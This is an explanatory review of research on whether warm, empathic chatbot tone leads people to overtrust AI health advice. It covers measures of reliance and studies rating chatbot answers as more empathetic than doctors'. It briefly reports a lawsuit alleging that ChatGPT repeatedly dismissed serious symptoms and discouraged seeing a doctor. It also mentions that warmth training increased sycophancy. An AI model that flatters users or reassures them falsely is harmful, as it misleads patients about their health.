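# Warm and empathic tone and overtrust in AI health advice

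## What warmth, trust and overtrust mean and how they are measured

People who ask a chatbot about their health usually get a kind, patient and readable answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether this manner leads people to accept the advice even when it is wrong. They call this problem overtrust, which means trusting an adviser more than its accuracy warrants. Testing whether a warm tone causes overtrust requires clear definitions and careful measurement.

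In July, more than 300 million people a week were bringing health questions to ChatGPT, by the company's own count in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, reported over 40 million daily health users and said that seven in ten health conversations in the United States took place outside clinic hours, when there is often no doctor to ask. These counts do not separate questions about insurance bills from questions about chest pain.

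In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report a national survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June for the Pew Research Center. Of these adults, 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, 18% to ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Among users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% called it unhelpful. These ratings are users' own judgments, and someone who followed a wrong answer without noticing could also call it helpful.

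Four large companies now offer a health service built on a chatbot. Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to US adults in July, can draw on a user's medical records and Apple Health data. In *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*, Kahn (2026) reported in January that patients could ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude about their own health records. US subscribers to Claude's paid Pro and Max plans can also share sleep and movement data, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026). Copilot Health, in preview for US subscribers to Microsoft 365, covers symptoms, lab results and choosing a doctor, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*. Amazon's Health AI assistant also books appointments and handles prescription renewals. Many Americans use chatbots for diagnosis, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft state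 that their products are not for that purpose and Amazon rules it out unless a care provider is involved.

### Warmth, empathy and fluency

Perceived warmth is a reader's impression that a speaker is friendly and means well. The idea comes from the stereotype content model, developed by the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues. According to the model, people judge social groups on warmth, which concerns their intentions towards others, and competence, which concerns their ability to carry out those intentions. A kind neighbour who recommends useless remedies, for example, ranks high on warmth and low on competence.

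Researchers have since extended the model from people to computers. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews that work and cites a finding that warmth influences trust in AI more strongly than competence does. If this holds for medical questions, it is a problem, because readers should consider competence when judging whether an answer is right.

Expressed empathy is wording that recognises and responds to a person's feelings, whether or not the speaker feels anything. The sentence "waiting for a biopsy result is frightening" expresses empathy even if a program produced it. Perceived warmth is the reader's impression of the speaker, so it cannot be determined from the text alone. Experiments are needed to test whether such a sentence makes a program seem warm, and some readers may find it false or presumptuous coming from a machine.

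Studies that claim to vary "warmth" often vary different things. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the warm version of the chatbot opened with a greeting that praised the question, and it used emojis throughout its reply. This is friendly but not empathic in the sense above, because it doesn't respond to anyone's feelings. A null result with emojis is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a reply that acknowledges a patient's fear.

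Fluency is how easily a text reads and is understood, regardless of whether it is true. Warm chatbot answers also tend to be fluent, which makes warmth and fluency hard to separate outside the laboratory. People can distinguish ease from accuracy when asked about each separately. In an earlier Pew survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, more than 40% said that chatbots gave health information that was easy to understand, while 18% rated them extremely or very accurate. Ease may still influence people when they aren't asked to consider the two separately. The source label, meaning what readers are told about whether a doctor or an AI wrote an answer, may also matter.

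### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is the attitude that one can depend on an adviser, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Much of the thinking about trust in machines goes back to a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See. In Yazan and colleagues' summary, the paper treats trust as the attitude that links what users believe about a system to their intention to rely on it. Lee and See held that trust guides people most when they cannot fully understand the system. A patient reading about an unfamiliar drug is in a similar position.

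*When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay by Yarza Navarro-Schär for the MIT AgeLab, defines trust in an AI system as being willing to depend on it, knowing that it may be wrong, because one thinks it is able and well-meaning. These two qualities correspond to competence and warmth. A friendly tone could therefore raise trust by making the system seem well-meaning, which readers might accept in place of evidence that it is competent.

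Reliance is acting on the advice or adopting its answer, and researchers measure it by what people do. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Reliance is calibrated when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

Yarza Navarro-Schär illustrates overtrust with a lawsuit. A pastor from Florida is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT repeatedly told him his symptoms were harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while the people around him urged him to go to hospital. He entered intensive care on 13 July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If the allegations are true, his overreliance on ChatGPT was nearly fatal. However, the account does not isolate the effect of tone, and he might have believed a curt answer just as readily.

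OpenAI's January paper describes a case in which relying on ChatGPT helped. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, entered the symptoms of her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family had blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT's answer warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found it dangerously high and went to hospital. OpenAI picked the story to show its product in a good light, but it still shows how underreliance could have done harm, since a daughter who distrusted chatbots on principle would have accepted the family's explanation.

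The evidence is against drawing conclusions about reliance from measures of trust, even though the two are close in meaning and trust is easy to measure. In a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, about a third of adults had used AI for health information or advice, yet public trust in such information was relatively low. This is partly because non-users were particularly distrustful. People may also consult a source they only half believe because it is free and available at night.

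It is harder to learn from a poll how people act on AI health advice. KFF found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. These figures don't show who relied on the chatbot, because some people who did not follow up will have had only a cold, and some who saw a doctor went because the chatbot told them to. We can't tell whether these people's trust was calibrated without knowing what the advice was and whether it was right.

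The experiment by Yazan and colleagues distinguishes attitudes from behavior more clearly. Its 407 participants read a fictional case in which experts recommended a budget to cover the risks of a flood-barrier project, and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The researchers measured how far each person's confidence in the experts shifted, which they called persuasion, and whether the person changed the decision, which they called reliance. The assistant's tone affected persuasion but had no detectable effect on reliance. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more. Measuring only attitudes would therefore have given a misleading picture of how tone and self-rated knowledge related to reliance.

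Another weakness of trust ratings as a measure of overtrust is that there is no agreed way to convert them into levels of accuracy. If a patient rates a chatbot five out of seven for trustworthiness, a researcher who knows how often the chatbot is right still can't say whether that rating is too high or too low. Researchers can instead ask people how many answers in a hundred they expect to be correct and compare the guess with the true figure. That comparison shows whether people overestimate the chatbot's accuracy overall, but not whether they can tell which particular answers are wrong.

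### From a tone to a followed error

The claim that warm chatbots cause overreliance combines three causal claims: that certain wording makes a chatbot seem warm, that seeming warm raises trust, and that higher trust makes people accept advice, including wrong advice. Each needs its own evidence, since a study that supports one may not be evidence for the next.

To test the first link, an experimenter has to change the wording while keeping the medical content the same, then ask readers how warm the answer seemed. For the next link, Yazan and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route think the argument through, while people on the peripheral route respond to surface cues such as friendliness. Friendliness should therefore have the most influence on readers who cannot evaluate the argument. They cite one study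 in which warmth nudged people towards accepting an AI's answers when uncertainty was high.

A correlation between trust and acceptance does not show that trust causes acceptance. People who trust a chatbot more tend to follow its advice more, but they may simply like technology or have asked easier questions. In the flood-barrier experiment, trust predicted both persuasion and reliance, but the researchers found no indirect effect of the warm tone through trust, so the tone did not appear to explain why some people trusted more.

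Many studies do not measure overreliance, the last step in the chain, because doing so requires advice that is known to be wrong. Yazan and colleagues deliberately gave neither the experts nor the assistant a correct answer, so that accuracy would not confound the effect of presentation. This is a sensible way to study influence, but participants could not overrely in the strict sense because there was no error to accept.

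Making a model warmer can also harm readers without increasing their trust in it. Developers can add warmth by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, and this may change the model's advice as well as its tone. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which such training lowered accuracy and increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

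In some experiments, participants see the same medical content in different tones, so only their response can vary. In others, participants chat freely with two versions of a model, one of them trained to be warm, so the advice may vary too. The experimenter then has to check the accuracy of the answers before attributing participants' behavior to tone.

### How researchers measure acceptance

The simplest measures are the percentage of correct advice that people accept and the percentage of incorrect advice that they accept. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap. The gap is 100 points for someone who accepts all the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin.

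When the advice is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a man puts his chance of a heart attack in the next ten years at 10%. A chatbot tells him 30%, and he settles on 20%. His weight of advice is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it fully. A value below 0 means he moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means he moved past it.

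Weight of advice captures partial influence, which a yes-or-no measure misses. But it doesn't show whether the advice made the estimate more accurate. If the man's true risk is 30%, he moved in the right direction but not far enough. If it is 12%, the advice moved his estimate from two percentage points off to eight. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, so a study of overreliance has to report it separately for good and bad advice. An average of 0.5 can also come from a group in which half the people adopted the advice fully and the other half ignored it. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero.

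### One hundred pieces of advice

These measures can support different conclusions, as an invented example shows. A chatbot gives 100 pieces of health advice, 90 right and 10 wrong. When its tone is neutral, people accept 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. When its tone is warm, they accept 80% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
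| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 63 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 27 | 18 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 | 3 |
| All mistakes | 32 | 25 |
| Gap between the acceptance rates | 20 points | 10 points |

People follow bad advice 7 times instead of 5, which is the harm that critics of warm chatbots worry about. They also reject good advice 18 times instead of 27, which is the benefit that defenders point to. Total mistakes fall from 32 to 25, but people become worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between how often they follow each has halved.

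Both can be true because the chatbot in the example is right nine times out of ten, so almost any push towards acceptance will reduce the number of mistakes. People who accepted all 100 pieces of advice without reading them would make only 10 mistakes, fewer than under either tone, but they would be using no judgement. Counting mistakes also treats following wrong advice and rejecting good advice as equally bad, which they seldom are in medicine.

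Which tone leads to fewer mistakes depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose the acceptance rates stay the same but only 50 of the 100 pieces of advice are right. With the neutral tone, people follow 25 wrong pieces and reject 15 right ones, making 40 mistakes. With the warm tone, they follow 35 wrong pieces and reject 10 right ones, making 45. The two tones lead to equal numbers of mistakes when two-thirds of the advice is right, so a warm tone with these effects would reduce mistakes if the adviser were right more often than that and increase them if it were right less often. Experimenters often need more errors than a good chatbot would make in order to have enough to study, so their raw counts of mistakes are a poor guide to everyday use. The separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are a better guide, though even those may change if people who see many errors grow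 wary.

A study should separate two effects in this example. The first is that people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the warm tone had raised both acceptance rates by ten points, to 80% for right advice and 60% for wrong advice, followed errors would have gone from 5 to 6 and the gap would have stayed at 20 points. People would have accepted more advice without becoming worse at discriminating between right and wrong advice. The second effect is a loss of discrimination, which occurs when acceptance of wrong advice rises faster than acceptance of right advice.

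The gap is a slightly crude instrument for this, because percentages run out of room near 100 and squeeze it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how readily people say yes from how well they tell two things apart, offers a correction. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the neutral tone this comes to 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. For the warm tone it is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. Had the warm tone made people readier to accept and done nothing else, d′ would have stayed at 0.52, and people who accepted 80% of the right advice would have accepted about 62% of the wrong. They accepted 70%. So of the 20-point rise in accepted errors, roughly 12 points come from greater readiness and 8 from poorer discrimination.

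The two effects call for different remedies. People who have become too ready to agree may need only a reason to hesitate, whereas people who can no longer tell which answers are bad need help checking them. Researchers cannot distinguish the two effects by showing people only wrong advice. Such a study could correctly show that warmth made people accept more errors, but warmth might have increased their acceptance of good advice just as much.

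For the second path, suppose that training for warmth raises the number of wrong answers from 10 to 14, but readers still accept 50% of wrong advice, as they did with the neutral tone. They then follow 7 wrong answers, the same number as with the warm tone in the table. The gap is still 20 points and d′ is still 0.52, because the readers have not changed. An experiment with fixed answers would miss this harm, which only a test of the model's accuracy would detect.

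## Studies that rate chatbot answers as more empathetic than doctors' answers

The belief that chatbots sound more caring than doctors comes largely from one comparison, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2023. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer health questions. In each, a doctor had answered a question in October 2022. That December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers put each question into a fresh session of the chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

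Three health professionals from a small team judged each pair of answers. The researchers first removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", then showed the judges the whole question and both answers in random order, labelled "response 1" and "response 2". The judges chose the better answer, then scored each from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its "empathy or bedside manner".

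The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Averaged over the three raters, 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers scored as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. For quality, 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers scored as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

ChatGPT's answers were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against the doctors' 52. A quarter of the doctors' replies had 17 words or fewer. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied that it sounded as if they would be fine, advised flushing the eye after any such accident and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT's answer opened with "I'm sorry to hear that", described how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that need urgent care and returned to the fear of blindness. It scored 4.67 for empathy,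 and the doctor's reply scored 2.33. But ChatGPT's answer also contained more practical help, so its sympathy may not be the only reason it scored higher.

To check whether length explained the result, Ayers and colleagues looked only at the doctors' longer replies. Raters still preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the doctor's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. But this check is weak, because the longest quarter included replies as short as 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168.

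On a question about a head injury, the three raters scored the doctor's information slightly higher than ChatGPT's, at 4.67 against 4.33, but they all preferred ChatGPT's answer, which had twice the doctor's score for empathy. This suggests that their preference did not depend only on the quality of the information.

### The pooled evidence from 2023 and 2024

Researchers soon ran similar comparisons in other specialties. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 of them, on subjects including cancer, lupus, thyroid disease, autism, blood tests and patients' complaints. In 13 of the comparisons, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals, who included physicians, surgeons, nurses and therapists.

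Thirteen of the studies had figures that the reviewers could pool, all for ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Since the studies used different scales, the reviewers converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The pooled difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. They equate this to about two points on a ten-point scale. If scores follow a bell curve, one can also work out the chance that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer outscores a randomly chosen human one:

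chance = Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 0.73

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. ChatGPT would win about three such contests in four.

That average covers very different results. The reviewers estimated that 97% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce. Individual results ranged from −0.99, which clearly favored dermatologists, to 2.08 for replies to complaints. Ayers and colleagues' result, 1.91, is near the top partly because they averaged three raters' scores for each answer. Averaging narrows the spread of scores, which enlarges any difference measured in standard deviations.

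The pooled difference in empathy ratings between chatbots' and doctors' answers was 1.03 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, but the interval for GPT-3.5 included zero, and the gap between the two models could be due to chance. Judging by the reviewers' figures, a new study of the same kind on GPT-4 would most likely find a difference between about zero and 2.1. A clinic therefore could not predict from the average how its own patients would compare chatbots' answers with doctors'.

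Both exceptions were dermatology studies. In one, by Reynolds and colleagues, physician raters found dermatologists more empathetic than GPT-3.5. Lay raters' scores leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other, coders counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chats with patients. Dermatologists used more of these phrases overall than Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, but the model used more compassionate phrases. Its developers had not instructed it to use empathic language.

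Reynolds and colleagues' result may have more to do with doctors knowing their patients than with dermatology. Theirs was one of only two studies in the review in which professionals answered their own patients, with access to their records. The other, on messages to internal medicine clinics, favoured GPT-4 by 0.48, about half the pooled figure. Two studies are too few to settle this, but doctors may well write more warmly to patients they know than to strangers on a forum.

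Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Four studies relied on Reddit, and seven used questions that the researchers had selected. Fourteen measured empathy with unvalidated tools, mostly a single question. The remaining study had patients rate the answers on the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire designed for patients to rate a consultation. It found a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations between GPT-3.5 and neurologists, which corresponds to about a 54% chance that a ChatGPT answer would be rated more empathetic than a neurologist's. However, that study covered just four emails, so its result is no more reliable than the others.

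A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a similar average difference of 1.02, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.60. The two reviews share some studies, including the one by Ayers and colleagues, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Patients, live conversations and newer models

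*DiaGuide-LLM* (Skjervold, Sævig and colleagues, 2025), a Norwegian study, collected 1,810 evaluations of answers to questions about diabetes from 273 people, about four-fifths of whom had the illness. The 113 questions came from public websites, mostly those of diabetes associations, where clinicians had already answered them. OpenAI's GPT-4o also answered them, under instructions to be compassionate and concise. Each participant saw one answer per question, without being told who had written it.

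GPT-4o's answers averaged 122 words and the professionals' 115. Participants still rated GPT-4o higher for empathy, but not by much. Among those with diabetes, 24% of ratings for GPT-4o and 17% of ratings for the professionals were the top score. GPT-4o's advantage was largest among people with the least education, but even they would rate its answer above a professional's only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Most of the gap that Ayers and colleagues found was absent in this study, where the answers were similar in length and most raters were patients. The studies differ in too many other ways to say which change mattered most.

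Other lay raters have favored the chatbot more clearly. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben and colleagues, 2025) replicated the Reddit result with a large online sample. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 real questions from a German website where specialists answer patients. According to Howcroft and colleagues' review, both patients and specialists found GPT-4's answers more empathetic than those from the website's specialists.

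Patients with cancer reached the opposite conclusion in a study from China. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, gathered 4,257 text consultation records from 17 oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 patients then rated both sets of answers without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of answers that each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy.

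| Purpose of the consultation | Author of the answer | Oncologists' ratings | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Doctors | 6% | 62% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | GPT-4 | 76% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment | Doctors | 30% | 70% |
| Deciding on treatment | GPT-4 | 47% | 17% |

The oncologists rated GPT-4 far higher than the doctors on messages that called for explanation. The patients rated the doctors slightly higher on those messages and far higher on treatment decisions. Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long answers looked caring to clinicians but made it hard for patients to find the key information. The doctors also knew many of the patients writing to them. If a patient reported feeling sick without mentioning chemotherapy, a doctor could consider whether the treatment was the cause, whereas GPT-4 might only suggest a change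 of diet. Patients could easily take such an answer as a sign that they had not been heard. However, the panel was small, with 20 volunteers who each had to judge more than 400 records.

There is less evidence from live encounters. The largest study in Howcroft and colleagues' review took place at a hospital reception, where a GPT-3.5 system answered 2,164 spoken queries. Software turned each patient's speech into text and the system's reply into audio, while a human expert blocked unsafe answers. The system scored 0.79 standard deviations above the reception nurses for empathy, but the raters read transcripts, so they could not hear the nurses' voices or see their faces.

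Those cues may matter a great deal. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* (2025) compared a chatbot with doctors who counselled patients in person before a scan. It cites research in which eye contact influenced patients' impressions of a doctor's empathy more than anything else. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, before urgent appointments. Doctors who had been able to read the chat or its summary beforehand rated this preparation helpful in 75% of 44 surveys. These ratings measure usefulness to the doctor, not how caring the patients found AMIE.

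Newer models have also been rated more empathetic than doctors in written comparisons. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used 50 questions posted on r/AskDocs in June 2025. Four medical practitioners rated answers from GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly higher for empathy than the most upvoted reply from a verified physician. GPT-5 scored lower for empathy than Gemini. The researchers warn against treating the Reddit replies as a benchmark for doctors.

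In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six senior diabetes specialists in Britain to answer questions about 12 invented patients with real glucose readings, writing as they would to a patient. A system running on GPT-5.1, which could look up guidelines and was instructed to be empathetic, answered the same 144 questions. Its answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.30 for the specialists' answers, the widest gap on any of the six qualities measured. The same six specialists rated the answers, though none rated their own. They were not told whether a specialist or the system had written each answer, but they guessed correctly in 81% of ratings, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores.

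### Hurried doctors and stand-in patients

Critics object that many of these comparisons are unfair to doctors. An article in Quartz in July pointed out that the doctors on Reddit were typing between patients, while ChatGPT had no other patients waiting. The doctors were also volunteers, answering people they would probably never meet. In *Unlikely Storyteller* (2026), 93.2% of physicians' replies contained no explicit supportive statement, compared with 68.8% of replies from a language model that had no special instructions. A chatbot can therefore outscore such doctors on empathy without being especially warm.

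Doctors seem to write short answers partly out of habit, not only because they are rushed on the forum. The specialists in Guo and colleagues' study had almost four weeks and no time limit, and the researchers suggested 150 to 250 words per answer. The specialists wrote 73 words on average, while the system wrote 211. Writing more might not have raised their empathy ratings, since their longer answers scored slightly lower for empathy than their shorter ones. Defenders of the ratings can add that many patients get hurried replies. A comparison with a rushed doctor is the relevant one for someone choosing at midnight between a chatbot and a two-line message the next day.

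A harder objection to answer is that the raters in all 15 studies were judging replies to someone else's question. Many were clinicians, and those in Ayers and colleagues' study were also its co-authors, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness. *The hope and the hype of artificial intelligence for syncope management* (2025) cites that study as showing that patients preferred the chatbot nearly 80% of the time, although no patients rated the replies.

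People who rate answers on patients' behalf do not always favor the chatbot more than patients do. In one study of thyroid questions in Howcroft and colleagues' review, patients saw a larger advantage for GPT-4 than surgeons did. In another, on lupus, patients who read the answers in English rated GPT-4 well above the rheumatologists, while patients who read them in Chinese saw no significant difference. Bai and colleagues' result shows that clinicians can misjudge what patients will find caring, but patients do not always prefer the doctor. Even the patients on these panels were not waiting for the answers themselves, and a person can appreciate a gentle paragraph about benign cysts more calmly when the lump is a stranger's.

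Single written replies also leave out most of what a doctor has to do. The chatbots in these comparisons seldom had to ask a follow-up question, correct a misunderstanding, or give bad news and deal with the reaction. Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026), in *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, argue that empathy in routine care also depends on timing and on adapting to what a patient reveals. The ratings don't measure these skills, so a chatbot that did well on first replies might be bad at them, or might be better than a tired doctor.

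Defenders' best reply is that the advantage has appeared in several countries and more than a dozen areas of medicine, with patients, students and clinicians as raters, and with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. No single flaw affects all of these studies. Answer length cannot explain the Norwegian result, and the use of Reddit cannot explain the British one. Defenders also argue, as *The hope and the hype* does, that patients need to feel heard but do not need the listener to have feelings. However, repeated results are less persuasive when studies share a design, and most of these studies had observers score isolated written answers. It is fair to conclude that observers usually find chatbots' written answers more empathetic than professionals' answers. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and patients may find doctors' replies more empathetic when the doctors know their case.

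### Empathy scores and belief in the advice

None of these comparisons tested whether a caring answer makes people believe wrong advice. Ayers and colleagues did not have raters check accuracy separately, so an answer with doubtful advice could still score well. In one of their published examples, a person who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. The doctor replied that it had probably reached the intestines and told them to go to an emergency room if they developed a stomach ache. ChatGPT also advised seeking care for symptoms, but added that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had already passed through. That assumption is doubtful, because a swallowed toothpick can pierce the bowel days later. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer and rated its quality 4.67.

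Chatbots' high ratings on simple questions also do not extend to difficult ones. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals submitted complex questions about medicines, and evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers as in physicians'.

A few of the studies asked about trust, which is closer to belief. In Bai and colleagues' study, patients rated GPT-4's answers on treatment decisions as at least moderately trustworthy in 51% of cases, compared with 93% for the doctors' answers. The oncologists judged 97% of GPT-4's answers and 98% of the doctors' fully accurate. If those judgments are right, the patients trusted GPT-4 too little on these messages. They also found its answers cold, which is consistent with warmth increasing trust. But they found the answers less complete too, which could have lowered their ratings of both warmth and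 trust.

The same difficulty affects every comparison in which a chatbot and a doctor write their own answers. In Ayers and colleagues' data, doctors' replies that scored higher for empathy also tended to score higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.32 for ChatGPT's answers. Raters may have taken kindness as a sign of good information, or thorough information as a sign of kindness, or some doctors may have put more effort into both.

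## How wording and the named author make an answer seem caring

Readers may judge a health answer by both its wording and who they think wrote it. Ayers and colleagues hid who wrote each answer, so their raters had little besides the wording to judge, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT knows that a machine is answering. To measure the two influences separately, other researchers have labeled chatbot answers as a doctor's and doctors' answers as a chatbot's.

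### Switching the labels

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall randomly selected 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions, each with one answer from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. The researchers attributed each answer to either a doctor or a chatbot, regardless of who had written it. Every participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 for empathy, trust and three other qualities. The table gives the average trust ratings from 1,454 US adults.

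| Stated author | ChatGPT's text | Doctor's text |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3.94 | 3.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.58 | 2.76 |

Participants trusted ChatGPT's text 0.82 points more than doctors' text under either label. Labeling either text as a doctor's raised trust by 0.36 points. Because the label had a smaller effect than the text, participants still trusted correctly labeled ChatGPT answers 0.46 points more than correctly labeled doctors' answers. ChatGPT's text also raised empathy ratings by about one point, and the doctor's label raised them by about 0.3. Trust was highest when ChatGPT's text was falsely labeled as a doctor's.

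The label result is less certain than the text result. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed an attention check, misremembered the stated author or could not summarise the question. That left 978 people who had seen the doctor label but only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the two groups started out equal, far more people failed the checks under the chatbot label, and those who remained may have been unusually alert to AI. The groups that read each text stayed nearly equal in size, so this problem hardly affects the comparison between texts.

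### What the chatbot's answers contained

Eleven trained students then coded the answers for 13 features, each on a three-point scale, without knowing that a chatbot had written any of them. The table shows ten of the features. The last column gives the gap between ChatGPT and the doctors in standard deviations.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Doctors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
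| Listening to the individual patient | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validating feelings | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

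ChatGPT's answers differed from the doctors' more in structure and medical information than in the validation and reassurance that most people would call warm, such as "It's understandable that you're feeling anxious". Readers who trusted its answers more may have liked the kindness, but they may also have valued the extra explanation, the clear steps or the sense that someone had taken time over their question. All of these varied together, so the 0.82-point gain in trust cannot be credited to warmth alone. The researchers also did not check which answers were correct, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

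Readers do not seem to separate kindness sharply from usefulness. Doctors' answers scored higher for empathy when they had a clear structure and encouraged follow-up, and also when they showed more validation, listening and reassurance. Together, the coded features explained 62% of the variation in the doctors' empathy scores but only 22% in ChatGPT's, so they did not capture much of what made some chatbot answers seem kinder than others. This analysis predicted empathy ratings, and nobody has shown which of the features raised trust.

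Some caring sentences are also medical claims. In one exchange, a 28-year-old feared an undiagnosed narrowing of the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT replied that it was understandable to feel anxious, which makes no claim about the patient's health. A doctor answering the same question promised that the patient would "not drop dead suddenly" from the condition. That promise is comforting but could be false, and the doctor had just listed a tear in the aorta among the ways the condition can kill. An experimenter who adds reassurance to one version of an answer may therefore change the advice as well as the tone.

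Wording can make an answer seem caring without making it longer. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared replies to people who had asked for emotional support on Reddit. GPT-4 Turbo and human writers with a background in psychology both averaged 234 words, but raters gave GPT-4 Turbo 4.18 for empathy and the humans 3.71. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 4.14 with 147 words. The requests were not medical, so the result is weak evidence of how much a warm phrase adds to a diagnosis.

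The researchers also identified ten "tactics" in the replies and found that the models nearly always used the same few in the same order, restating the person's situation and validating their feelings before giving advice and information. This pattern fitted between 88% and 92% of replies from each of three models, compared with 61% of the human replies. Some of the people who replied described similar experiences of their own, which the three models never did.

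A doctor who acknowledges a patient's fear has at least read the message closely enough to notice it, and may have given the medical question the same attention. But if chatbots open all their health answers with sympathy, readers can't use it to judge the advice that follows. GPT-4 Turbo validated feelings in 90% of its replies, so a validating sentence in any one of them is little evidence of special care.

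### The same advice from a doctor or an AI

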